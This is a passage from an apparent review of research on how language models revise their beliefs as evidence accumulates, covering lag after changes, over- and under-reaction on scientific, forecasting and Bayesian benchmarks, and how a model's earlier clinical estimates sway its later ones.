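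Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS were both about 38% accurate overall, but Gemma tended to repeat wrong answers, while GPT-OSS kept changing to new ones. Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro far less obstinate and more adaptable, but also somewhat more volatile.

A low lag figure isn't necessarily good, because a model that never recovers from a mistake has no lag. The figure counts every switch to the correct answer after the passage where that answer became correct, including when a model gave the correct answer, changed it and then changed back.

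Kim and colleagues also divide the errors by when they occur. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 56.2% of the time. It was wrong 5.1% of the time before first finding the current correct answer, 31.8% of the time after finding it, and 7.0% of the time in periods when it never found the answer. Slowness therefore accounted for only about an eighth of its errors, and most came after it had already found the correct answer.

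In a text of 65 passages, a delay of 5.1% is about three passages per question. Each question has between five and six successive correct answers on average, so the delay is about half a passage per answer. For Qwen3 with reasoning, the slowest model in this comparison, it is about one passage per answer.

Both figures probably understate the delay. If the answer changes again before a slow model catches up, the result is recorded as a miss, with no delay. Gemma missed the answer entirely 30.3% of the time, so the fact that only 5.4% of its answers were late doesn't show that it updates quickly. A model that keeps changing its answer will also sometimes hit the correct one by luck, which shortens the measured delay.

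Some of the volatility may also be due to chance, because Kim and colleagues ran each model once and sampled the open models' answers with some randomness. Accuracy also fell as the text grew longer, especially on the scattered facts, so some errors may occur because it is hard to find one sentence among 100,000 tokens.

### A jump in a series of numbers

In a series of numbers, the experimenter knows exactly what the model should predict. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B 1,000 numbers with an average of 300, then switched the average to 700 while keeping the spread (standard deviation) at 100. The centre of the model's predictions moved quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. That is about 150 numbers, since each number takes two tokens with its comma.

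Sarfati and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer who assumes that the source never changes. Such an observer averages everything it has seen, so its prediction after *n* new numbers is

(1,000 × 300 + *n* × 700) / (1,000 + *n*)

This standard gives only 352 after 150 new numbers and still only 500 after 1,000. The model moved much faster, so it over-reacted by this standard, but the standard is a poor one for a source that has changed.

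An observer who allowed for change would also move quickly. Suppose the first number after a change is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 999. Seeing 700 is then about 750 times more probable if the source has changed than if it has not, which is about 29 decibans of evidence. A few such numbers would outweigh even very long odds against a change.

The slow return of the spread is harder to justify. If this observer forgot the old numbers and knew that the spread was still 100, ten new numbers would bring the spread of its predictions down to about 105. An observer who didn't know the spread, or who expected further changes, would reasonably stay uncertain for longer. The model had also needed about 100 numbers to learn the original distribution, so relearning took at least as long as learning from scratch.

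When the series switched back and forth between the two averages every 1,000 numbers, the model adjusted faster after later switches than after early ones. A single half-life therefore can't describe how quickly a model adjusts, because its speed may depend on what it has already seen in the task.

### Why the units of speed are not interchangeable

| Experiment | Unit of time | Sign of having caught up |
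|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Fraction of the reasoning trace written before the correction | Correct final answer |
| Zou and colleagues | Actions after the message | Completed task |
| Kim and colleagues | Passages read after the change | First correct answer |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Numbers read after the jump | Predictions with the new average and the right spread |

These experiments don't show that Llama-3.2-1B, which settled in 300 tokens, reacts faster than Qwen3, which was about one 2,000-token passage late. In the number series, 2,000 tokens contain 1,000 relevant observations, while in OAKS they contain one or two of the scattered facts, which may have nothing to do with the question. Kim and colleagues also check the answer only at the end of each passage, so they can't detect a delay of 300 tokens.

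How well a model seems to handle late corrections can also depend on whether their timing is measured as a fraction of the reasoning trace or as a fixed number of steps. A correction at step 50 may be early in a long problem but too late in a short one. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) sent corrections to Qwen models after a set number of reasoning steps. As corrections came later, accuracy fell faster on questions about images than on mathematics problems, partly because the image questions needed less reasoning, and some corrections arrived after the model had already answered.

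Counting a model's actions can miss differences in how much it reasons. In tests by Zou and colleagues, a message adding requirements changed the average number of actions by less than one for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But compared with runs without the message, Haiku wrote about 1,700 more tokens per task, roughly twelve times Opus's increase of about 140.

The time a model takes per token depends on whether it is reading or writing. It can read many tokens of a prompt at once, but it normally writes its reasoning one token at a time, so 300 tokens of new evidence take much less time than 300 tokens of reasoning about it. The time also depends on the model and the hardware. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average to solve a LiveCodeBench problem on their processors.

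None of these four experiments tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so they don't show how quickly the strongest models of late 2026 catch up. Even a model that adjusts quickly to new evidence may react late, because the evidence may not enter its context window right away. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls this the stale state problem. In many systems, an agent receives a new observation only after it acts, so it may spend all its reasoning on a situation that no longer exists. In the video game *Frogger*, where the player has to dodge traffic, passing each new observation to the agent while it was still reasoning let it change its plan and avoid a collision. An agent that reasons for six minutes between actions and receives observations only after each action can react up to six minutes late, even if it needs only ten tokens to take the new information into account.

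## Do models move too little or too much as evidence accumulates?

A model that takes in new information promptly can still give it the wrong weight. When evidence arrives piece by piece, some studies find that models revise their beliefs too much at each step, and others find that they hardly revise them at all. The studies disagree partly because they use different evidence, models and standards for a correct revision.

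### Over-reaction to laboratory results

The most detailed evidence of over-reaction comes from Igoe and colleagues, whose benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 biological hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing. The hypotheses concern how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. A real measurement determines whether each hypothesis counts as true, and about half do.

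One hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a gene called LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The model receives only related results, not the measurement that tests this directly. In one result, the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cancer cells, and in another, it raised that activity by a similar amount in skin cancer cells. Neither is strong evidence about stomach cells, so a careful reader would revise their belief only a little.

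The researchers took 256 test hypotheses from each field and asked each model for a probability with no results, then with one, and so on up to sixteen. This gave 12,288 revisions per model. They used the log-odds slope described earlier to compare the size of the revisions with how often the hypotheses proved true. A slope of 1 is correct, and anything lower is over-reaction.

Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, had the lowest slope, 0.13, when it answered without reasoning. Its revisions were about eight times too large. When it went from 50% to 91%, a revision of 10 decibans, the outcomes justified going only to about 57%. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained on these tasks had the highest slope, 0.89, the only one statistically compatible with 1. The slopes for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol fell between these two.

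On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results, lowered it after contrary ones, and changed it little after inconclusive ones. The models were worse at judging which results mattered most. In the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to summaries of a drug's effect on the whole genome than to measurements of the gene in question. Biologists had ranked the summaries as less relevant, though Igoe and colleagues accept that the ranking could be wrong.

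A model can over-react at each step and still change little overall, because steps in opposite directions cancel. After sixteen results, Opus 5 had moved an average of 1.4 decibans toward the truth, the least of any model. Qwen3 without reasoning had moved the most, 4.4 decibans, and had the worst Brier score. A researcher who compared only the first and last readings might therefore have concluded that Opus 5 updated too little.

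### How a revision can be too large and a probability too low

Igoe and colleagues also describe the untrained models as underconfident, meaning that hypotheses proved true more often than the models' stated probabilities implied. A model can be underconfident in this sense and still over-react to evidence, because underconfidence concerns the level of a probability, while the slope concerns changes in it.

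Suppose half of a set of hypotheses are true, but a model initially gives each one a 20% probability. It then sees one result for each hypothesis. Each result is worth 3 decibans for or against its hypothesis, but the model treats it as worth 6.

| | Correct belief | Model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 50% | 20% |
| After a supporting result | 67% | 50% |
| After a contrary result | 33% | 6% |

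The model's revisions are twice as large as they should be, which gives a slope of 0.5, but all three of its probabilities are too low. In the supporting case, over-reaction brings the model closer to the correct probability, because a revision of the correct size would have left it at 33%.

Much of the models' error came from forecasts that were too low overall. Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.277 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.288, both worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. The researchers then shifted and stretched each model's log-odds by a fixed rule, fitted to the outcomes of other hypotheses in the same field. This improved the scores to 0.200 and 0.206. The models had extracted useful information from the results but expressed it on the wrong scale. Telling them to start from 50% modestly improved the overall level of their forecasts but made them worse at ranking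 true hypotheses above false ones.

### How much of the over-reaction is noise?

Some of the over-reaction in EDB-Bio could come from chance variation between a model's answers. But one of the models Igoe and colleagues trained, a classifier version of Qwen3, always gives the same answer to the same text because its final layer outputs a probability directly instead of writing one. Its slope was still only 0.41. Its probability may jump when the added text contains something irrelevant, but such a jump is a real error in its response to evidence.

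The over-reaction that Akke and colleagues measured also remained after they corrected for noise. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a few rounds of experiments to find the best combination of ingredients or conditions. One task had 1,728 possible combinations of base, solvent, concentration, temperature and ligand (a molecule that tunes a metal catalyst), and allowed ten batches of five experiments. In each round, another model read the reasoning and estimated the probability that each option belonged to the best combination.

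These beliefs moved more than a rational agent's would in every round. The first results moved them about three times as far as later ones did, but a large first step is natural when a model has seen no data. Beliefs inferred from the combinations that the models chose to test agreed fairly well with the ratings (a correlation of 0.76), so emphatic wording in the reasoning is unlikely to explain the result.

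Noise probably accounts for some of the over-reaction in EDB-Bio, especially in models that write out a probability, but these two checks show that noise can't account for all of it.

### The same evidence in a different order

Igoe and colleagues tested whether the order of the evidence changes the final belief by placing one compelling result first, fourth, seventh or last in a list of ten. They filled the other nine places with the same neutral results in every list.

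They also tested how models combine conflicting evidence. For a supporting result, they created a second result with an effect of the same size in the opposite direction. They showed the model each result alone, then both together. If the weights add, the revision from the pair should equal the sum of the two separate revisions. The table gives the average departure from that sum, along with each model's Brier score. A positive figure for the first-place effect means the supporting result raised the model's belief more when it came first.

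| Model | Brier score | First-place effect (decibans) | Error in combining a conflicting pair (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.334 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.193 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Trained Qwen3, reasoning | 0.207 | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Trained classifier | 0.177 | +1.01 | 4.16 |

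The order effects were small. The largest, in the classifier, would move a belief only from 50% to 56%. GPT-5.6-Sol showed no clear effect, and Opus 5 slightly favoured later evidence. Reasoning before answering reduced the advantage of earlier evidence by about half a deciban in both the original Qwen3 and its trained version, which left the trained version slightly favouring later evidence.

The errors with conflicting pairs were more serious. An error of 7.5 decibans is enough to move a belief from 50% to 85%. The weights need not add exactly, because a contradictory pair might show something that neither result shows alone, such as a gene that responds erratically. But that would hardly justify an error as large as Qwen3's.

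### What training on outcomes changed

The three trained models, which Igoe and colleagues call Ibis0, learned from a proper scoring rule. This is a reward that is highest on average when a forecaster states the true probability. Two of them received 1 minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If hypotheses of some kind are true 70% of the time, the average penalty for stating *p* is

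0.7 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.3 × *p*²

which is smallest when *p* is 0.7. The model gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. The classifier learned from a different proper rule, based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome.

The reward scores only individual forecasts, not the changes between them, yet it raised the slope of Qwen3 without reasoning from 0.13 to 0.89. The slope excludes the 68% of results after which this model left its probability unchanged, so the increase warrants some caution. The classifier had the best Brier score, but its revisions were more than twice as large as they should have been.

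When the researchers trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in how well its probabilities matched actual frequencies, but essentially none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. The first improvement may have transferred so well only because half of the hypotheses in each field were true.

Igoe and colleagues also used the trained models to choose which experiment to look at next. They simulated possible results for each candidate and picked the experiment expected to reduce the classifier's uncertainty the most. The first experiment chosen this way gave 0.155 bits of information (one bit is enough to settle a question that stands at 50%), compared with 0.062 bits for the best choice by a model that picked an experiment directly and 0.023 for a random choice. However, the same classifier guided the choices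 and measured the information gained, which favours this method. A trained model that picked an experiment directly did no better than the untrained ones, so better probabilities didn't automatically lead to better decisions.

### How strong is the evidence for under-reaction?

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each matching a yes-or-no question from the forecasting website Metaculus with a news item. Six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters made one forecast as of the day the question opened and another, with the news item in the prompt, as of the day of the news. The standard for each revision was the change in the site users' combined forecast between the two dates.

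The models' stated probabilities moved in the same direction as the crowd's in only 22% to 35% of cases. Choosing at random between up, down and no change would match the crowd a third of the time. The models did better when the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, and the best one matched the crowd 49% of the time. The two larger models in that test leaned toward "no change". Yuan and colleagues conclude that models get the direction right more often than the size, and that their revisions are far too small.

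The evidence that the models revised their beliefs too little is weaker than the evidence that they followed the news badly. The size of revisions was measured by the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, which penalises changes that are too large and too small equally. The models also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, while the crowd's forecast could move by a single percentage point. A model whose belief rose from 61% to 64% would probably have answered 6 both times and appeared not to react.

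The crowd also had more information. Its forecast reflected everything that had happened since the question opened, but the model saw only the title and headline of one article, so a smaller revision may have been the right response. Agreement with the crowd fell in the two larger reasoning models when they were given all the intervening news items in order, although the extra information should have narrowed the gap. The study is most often cited as evidence of under-reaction, but it also found over-reaction. In the version of the test that asked only for a direction, one of these two models wrongly predicted a rise in 278 cases where the crowd hadn't moved, up from 221 with a single item.

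Experiments by Qiu and colleagues, described by van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, provide a different kind of evidence for under-reaction. In each of five rounds, a model playing a travel assistant recommended one of three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and cost. After each round the model learned which flight the user preferred, so it could gradually work out, for example, that the user cared about stops but not price.

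An assistant programmed to apply Bayes' rule improved from round to round and reached 81% accuracy by the end. The language models often stopped improving after the first round, and some seemed to rely on fixed assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest flight. Human participants improved more than most of the models but did not match the Bayesian assistant.

A plateau in accuracy shows that a model isn't accumulating evidence. The model may be under-reacting to each new choice by ignoring what the user chooses, or over-reacting by following the latest choice and forgetting the earlier ones. An experimenter can't distinguish these failures from accuracy alone, but could do so by changing only the most recent choice and measuring how much the recommendation changes.

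Whatever the cause, training helped. The researchers fine-tuned models on conversations with two kinds of assistant. The oracle always recommended the flight the user wanted, even in the first round, before the user had revealed any preferences. The Bayesian assistant made reasonable guesses based only on what the user had revealed so far, and was often wrong at first. Imitating the Bayesian assistant worked better because its recommendations showed how to use what the user had revealed, while the oracle's early answers depended on information the models didn't have.

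After this Bayesian teaching, the models agreed with the Bayesian assistant about 80% of the time and gave more weight to choices that revealed more about the user. The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and web shopping. Tools may offer an alternative to training. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated from text alone, but concluded that they could already make complex updates with suitable tools.

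### Do larger or newer models react more?

The models in EvolveCast were small, whereas most of the over-reaction described above comes from larger ones. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether size matters by giving the same evidence to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

In the simplest task, the models saw 100 tosses of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and predicted the next toss after each one. Size was the main difference between the models that under-reacted and those that over-reacted. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved too far toward 0% or 100%.

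But the way the researchers measured the models' beliefs may exaggerate the over-reaction. They asked each model to predict the next toss and took the probability of the token for "heads" as its belief about the coin. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single prediction is always heads, so a capable model could put 99% on "heads" while correctly estimating the coin's bias at 75%. Jang and colleagues found this kind of gap in GPT-4o. Igoe and colleagues avoided this problem by having the language models state a probability.

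A second task tested a model's inference separately from its use of that inference. The model saw 50 film ratings from an unknown user, with the titles hidden, and descriptions of four types of user. It had to work out which type the user was and predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with those from Bayes' rule using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. On their scale, 0 means the two sets are identical and 100 means they don't overlap.

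| Model (billions of parameters) | Distance for user type | Distance for rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3) | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3 (8) | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14) | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32) | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 (70) | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger models identified the type of user more accurately, but their predicted ratings were further from the Bayesian ones. It helped in some cases to tell a model which type it had just judged most likely, so part of the problem is that models fail to use what they have inferred.

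Overconfidence may explain another part of the distance. People of the same type still rate a film differently, so the correct prediction is spread over several ratings. If Bayes' rule gives four stars a 45% chance and a model gives it 99%, the distance is at least 54, even if the model has identified the user's type perfectly. The comparison was also somewhat unfair, since the models had only each type's average rating for a film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of ratings.

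Models also moved toward extremes in a medical task, where they read a patient's symptoms over several messages and classified the case as emergency, urgent, observation or routine. Even when the patient described the symptoms accurately, the models called 54% to 95% of the urgent cases emergencies. The larger models also tended to downgrade observation cases to routine. Sensible caution could explain the upgrades, since missing an emergency is worse than a false alarm, but it doesn't explain the downgrades.

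These results moderately support the idea that larger models react more strongly, at least among models of this generation, but they don't show that newer models do. The studies reporting under-reaction and those reporting over-reaction used different tasks as well as models of different ages, and none tested old and new models of similar size on the same evidence. In EDB-Bio, the two commercial models from 2026 over-reacted less than the older Qwen3.

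### Does the strength of the evidence matter?

Models may over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, as people often do. Over-reaction to weak evidence fits the EDB-Bio findings, since most single results there are weak. It also fits card-drawing experiments that Akke and colleagues cite, in which language models over-reacted to weak signals.

For strong evidence, the best source is Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *The α-Law of Observable Belief Revision in Large Language Model Inference*. They had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 assign probabilities to candidate answers to science, mathematics and reasoning questions, showed them the result of checking the answers, and asked again. They found that a power law described the revisions well. For any two answers, it says that

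posterior odds = (prior odds × likelihood ratio)^α

where an exponent α of 1 is Bayes' rule. The average exponent was 1.16, and it ranged from 1.03 to 1.31 across models and sets of questions. In the payment example, an exponent of 1.16 would raise the posterior from the correct 80% to about 83%. This is a slight excess, and there is no sign of under-reaction.

The exponent depends on how strong the researchers assumed the evidence to be. On multiple-choice questions, they assumed the check gave 90% probability to the verified answer and split the other 10% equally among the rest. With four options, this favours the verified answer over any other by a factor of 27, or about 14 decibans. A model that started with equal probabilities, took the check to be 94% reliable and applied Bayes' rule perfectly would also have an exponent of 1.16. The check compared answers with the known correct ones,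 so a model had good reason to consider it more than 90% reliable.

The exponent also applies to the prior. With no new evidence, a model that followed this law would move from 80% to 83%, and from 20% to 17%. An exponent above 1 therefore combines over-reaction to evidence with the entrenchment that He and Shirado measured. Farmer and colleagues tried to separate the two by using different exponents for the prior and the evidence. The exponents were about equal for GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the evidence about 10% more weight than the prior. But these estimates are unreliable when the prior probabilities are nearly equal, because the prior then has almost no effect to measure.

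When Farmer and colleagues repeated the process for seven steps with GPT-4, the exponent fell from 0.84 to 0.54. This could mean that GPT-4 under-reacts more as evidence accumulates, but giving the later feedback less weight would be correct if it largely repeated the earlier feedback. GPT-4 is also an older model, so the test doesn't show what GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4 would do over several steps.

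These studies therefore partly support the idea that the strength of evidence explains whether models move too little or too much. Models over-reacted more to the weak results in EDB-Bio than to the strong checks used by Farmer and colleagues, though the models and methods also differed. None of these studies shows that strong evidence causes under-reaction. Strength also can't explain the results of the coin task in *BayesBench*, where models of different sizes made opposite errors with the same tosses.

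### The starting belief, and numbers versus prose

A model might react more strongly to new data when it has no firm opinion to start with. Akke and colleagues tested this with three versions of each task that removed background knowledge in stages. The first gave the real names and properties of the chemicals, the second replaced most of the names with generic labels, and the third had no visible connection to chemistry, with options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch". The models over-reacted in all three versions, so the over-reaction didn't depend on whether they had relevant knowledge to start from.

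The starting probability doesn't explain the slopes in EDB-Bio either, because Igoe and colleagues compared revisions that began from similar beliefs, but it helps explain why the final probabilities were too low. How firmly a model holds its starting belief could still matter, but neither study measured that.

Akke and colleagues suggest another cause, which they call context-stickiness: the models rely too heavily on the data already in the context window. Exploring new options came up in 92% of the models' reasoning traces, but the models mostly picked combinations close to ones they had already tested. Giving them a tool that estimated where the uncertainty was greatest helped only partly. The models explored more widely when the researchers also removed the table of past results, so that the models could learn from the data only through the tool.

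This may also resolve an apparent conflict with earlier work. According to Akke and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues found in 2025 that models chose experiments no worse when the results were randomly shuffled among the experiments, and concluded that the models ignored feedback. But the shuffled text still contains the same combinations, so a model that stays close to whatever it has already tried would behave similarly with or without shuffling, even if its beliefs moved too much with each result.

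The last candidate, the form of the evidence, doesn't explain all the results. Models mostly over-reacted to measurements in EDB-Bio and the chemistry tasks, and EvolveCast reports that they under-reacted to headlines. But the models in the flight assistant experiment stopped learning even though they saw prices, times and numbers of stops. In *BayesBench*, patients described their symptoms in words, and the larger models moved to extreme beliefs.

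None of these experiments gave the same model the same evidence in both forms. In the payment example, one copy of a run could receive a table of how often the failed-write line appears in each kind of outage, followed by the line itself. Another copy could receive the same facts in an engineer's written report. Any consistent difference between their revisions would come from the form. Repeating the test with facts worth 1, 5 and 25 decibans would also show whether the error changes with the strength of the evidence.

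## Does a model's own earlier answer distort its next one?

During a long task, a model's earlier conclusions stay in its context window. In the payment example, the model might note after a few queries that a read-only database is 20% likely, then reread that note each time it reconsiders. The note is useful if the log lines behind it are no longer in the context window. If they are still there, a model that relies on both the note and the lines counts the same evidence twice. An error in the note may also affect every later estimate.

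The belief entrenchment that He and Shirado measured is only a correlation between earlier and later beliefs. A causal test has to change the earlier answer and keep everything else the same.

### Intensive-care patients, with and without the earlier estimate

Zeng and Zhang (2026) ran such a test on hospital records in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. They took 1,000 intensive-care patients who went on a ventilator between 12 and 72 hours after admission, and matched each with a patient of the same sex, similar age and same unit who did not. They collected each patient's vital signs, oxygen supply and laboratory results at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, leaving out any time after ventilation began. This gave 6,580 snapshots. For each snapshot, a model estimated the probability that the patient would go on a ventilator in the next 24 hours.

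The model assessed each snapshot twice, once from the patient's data alone and once with its assessment of the previous snapshot added. That earlier assessment included its probability and the evidence it had listed for and against, and the model was told to keep or revise it. The main model, Qwen3-8B, always gave the same answer to the same text, so chance variation can't explain any difference between the two assessments.

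Seeing the previous assessment changed the estimate by an average of 14.9 percentage points in the 4,580 snapshots that had one. The new estimate was further from the outcome than the estimate made without the previous assessment in 46.2% of cases, closer in 30.3% and unchanged in the rest. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the estimate and an outcome of 0% or 100%, rose by 3.6 points. Results were almost the same in a second set of 2,000 patients, where the event was starting drugs to treat dangerously low blood pressure. The earlier assessment increased the error in 46.7% of those cases and reduced it in 28.8%.

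### How much of the harm was a general rise in the estimates?

Estimates made with the earlier assessment were also 9.5 points higher on average, and this alone could account for the extra error. The outcome was usually "no", because half of the snapshots came from patients who never went on a ventilator and some of the others came more than 24 hours before ventilation. Raising every estimate would therefore increase the error more often than it reduced it. For example, if ventilation followed within 24 hours of 31% of the snapshots, adding 9.5 points to every fresh estimate would raise the mean absolute error by 9.5 × (0.69 − 0.31), or 3.6 points, which equals the observed increase.

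The Brier score is a fairer measure because it doesn't reward shifting every estimate toward the more common outcome. It rose only from 0.281 to 0.284, although this comparison includes the first snapshots, which had no earlier assessment. The earlier assessment therefore changed the model's answers a lot but made them only slightly worse overall.

The answers were poor to begin with. Both Brier scores are worse than always answering 50% would earn. Given a random snapshot that led to ventilation and another that didn't, Qwen3-8B's fresh estimate would be higher for the first only 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study is therefore better evidence of how far an earlier estimate moves a later one than of how much it would hurt a competent forecaster's accuracy.

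Zeng and Zhang repeated the comparison with seven other open models, and the mean absolute error rose in all eight, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Of the estimates whose accuracy changed, 60% got worse in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 57% in the 32-billion-parameter version. The share was also lower in the larger of two Mistral models, at 53% compared with 58%, but slightly higher in the larger of two versions of MedGemma, a medical model.

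### Changing the evidence

Zeng and Zhang tested the response to evidence by inventing new measurements while keeping the earlier assessment and measurements fixed. In the strong version, worsening evidence raised the patient's breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute, lowered blood oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points and increased supplementary oxygen by 4 litres a minute. Improving evidence made the opposite changes. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in Qwen3-8B's estimate over 4,545 cases.

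| Strength of evidence | Worsening | Improving | Difference in size | Difference after correcting for room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 | 4.8 | −0.03 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 | 12.1 | +0.06 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 | 19.7 | +0.16 |

The model moved in the right direction in at least 97% of cases with worsening evidence and 87% with improving evidence, and it nearly always moved further when the evidence was stronger.

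Two control messages served as placebos. One stated that there were no new measurements, and the estimate never changed. The other repeated the old measurements, and the estimate stayed the same in 97% of cases and moved by an average of 0.7 points. The model was therefore not just reacting to the arrival of a message, though it could have passed both tests by copying its previous estimate.

### Does bad news really count for more?

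Worsening evidence moved the estimate further than improving evidence did, but part of this may come from the limits of the probability scale. A model at 30% can rise by 70 points and fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the room available:

upward response = rise / (100 − earlier estimate)

downward response = fall / earlier estimate

A model that rises 45 points from 30% covers 64% of the distance to 100%. If it instead falls 25 points, it covers 83% of the distance to 0%, so the fall becomes the larger response. The last column of the table gives the average upward response minus the average downward one. After this correction, the model reacted slightly more to improvement when the evidence was subtle, and more to worsening when the evidence was moderate or strong.

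Even a perfect reasoner would not score zero on this measure. If a belief starts at 20%, 12 decibans of evidence in its favour raises it to 80%, which covers 75% of the distance to 100%. The same amount of evidence against it lowers it to about 1.5%, which covers 92% of the distance to zero. Bayes' rule therefore produces an apparent tilt toward falls when the belief starts below 50%, and toward rises when it starts above. Comparing the changes in decibans would avoid this. But the flaw can't explain the strong-evidence result, because the tilt toward worsening was largest (0.32) among patients with the lowest earlier estimates, where the flaw would produce a tilt in the opposite direction.

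A more serious problem is that equal changes in the measurements may not be equally strong evidence. Healthy oxygen saturation is roughly 95% to 100%, so a patient at 96% can fall seven points to an alarming 89% but cannot rise by seven. The researchers kept the invented values within physiological limits, so for patients already near the top of the range, the improvement must have been smaller than the worsening it was paired with. These were probably also the patients with the lowest estimates. Some of the asymmetry may therefore be correct. To find out how much, we would need to know how often patients with each change go on to need a ventilator.

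If the asymmetry is an error, it could explain why the model's estimates were higher when it saw its earlier ones. If a model raises its estimates more readily than it lowers them, they will tend to creep upward when it bases each one on the last.

### Changing the earlier estimate

In the other intervention, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and replaced the earlier assessment with an invented one. It gave a ventilation risk of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% and left every other field empty. Raising this number from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by an average of 26.2 points, about a third of the 80-point difference. The effect was 24.5 points for the blood-pressure drugs. However, for 30% of the ventilation snapshots, the estimate fell at least once as the supplied number rose.

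The study also reports that mean absolute error was 26.2 points higher with misleading numbers, such as 90% for a patient who did not go on a ventilator, than with helpful ones. This is the same finding in another form, because when the outcome is either 0% or 100%, the difference between the two errors must equal the difference between the two estimates.

### Should the model have ignored its earlier estimate?

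An earlier assessment can be informative because it records how the patient's condition looked six hours before. In ordinary runs, a link between one estimate and the next could therefore be reasonable. In this intervention, however, the researchers chose the numbers without regard to the patient, so the 26-point shift can't reflect the patient's condition.

That shows the number influenced the estimate, but the influence may have been reasonable, since the model had no information showing that the number was invented. The right weight depends on how the model should have interpreted the number. If it was a genuine prior, based on evidence missing from the current data, changing it from 10% to 90% should have raised the estimate by the full 19 decibans. The estimate rose from 37% to 63%, which is less than 5 decibans, so by this standard the model gave the number too little weight. If the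 number only repeated what the data already contained, it deserved no weight.

The right weight to give an earlier estimate here was probably close to zero. Each snapshot summarised the previous 24 hours of measurements, and all the snapshots fell within 24 hours of admission, so each new one still covered nearly all the evidence behind the earlier estimates. The model's estimates were also barely better than guesses, and the invented assessment came with no reasons. A little weight might be defensible, because the summaries left out the order of some measurements and the average of two imperfect judgements is often better than either. An earlier estimate would deserve more weight in a longer task where the old evidence has left the context window.

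### Warnings, filters and leaving the answer out

Zeng and Zhang tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they told the model to assess the current data before looking at its earlier assessment. In the other, they warned it that the earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date. Each change reduced the pull toward the earlier estimate by only about 1.4 points, and neither made the estimates more accurate. With the warning, the share of estimates that were worse than the fresh ones rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers had switched off the model's written reasoning, so it could not write down a fresh estimate first. The instruction to assess the data first might work better in a model that can.

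They also built a filter, Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update (EVLU), that lets the earlier assessment influence the new one only when the patient's measurements justify it. The filter works in three steps.

1. Compare the estimate made with the earlier assessment to the fresh one. Suppose they are 55% and 40%, so the earlier assessment has raised the estimate.
2. Let each of seven measurements, such as oxygen saturation and blood acidity, vote +1 if it has clearly worsened since the last snapshot, −1 if it has clearly improved and 0 otherwise, then add up the votes.
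3. Keep the 55% if the total is at least +2, and otherwise return to 40%. If the earlier assessment had lowered the estimate, the total would have to be −2 or below.

With this threshold of two votes, 46.9% of the accepted changes made the estimate worse, compared with 60.4% without the filter. But the filter accepted the earlier assessment's influence in only 258 of the 4,580 cases, or 5.6%. A threshold of three votes lowered the share that made the estimate worse to 41.6%, but accepted the influence in only 1.7% of cases.

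Random selections of 258 changes were harmful 60.4% of the time on average, so the filter did more than reduce the number of changes. But accepting a smaller proportion of increases may also have helped. Because the outcome was usually "no", lowering an estimate tended to reduce the error whatever the reason. A stricter test would compare the filter with random selections that had the same mix of increases and decreases.

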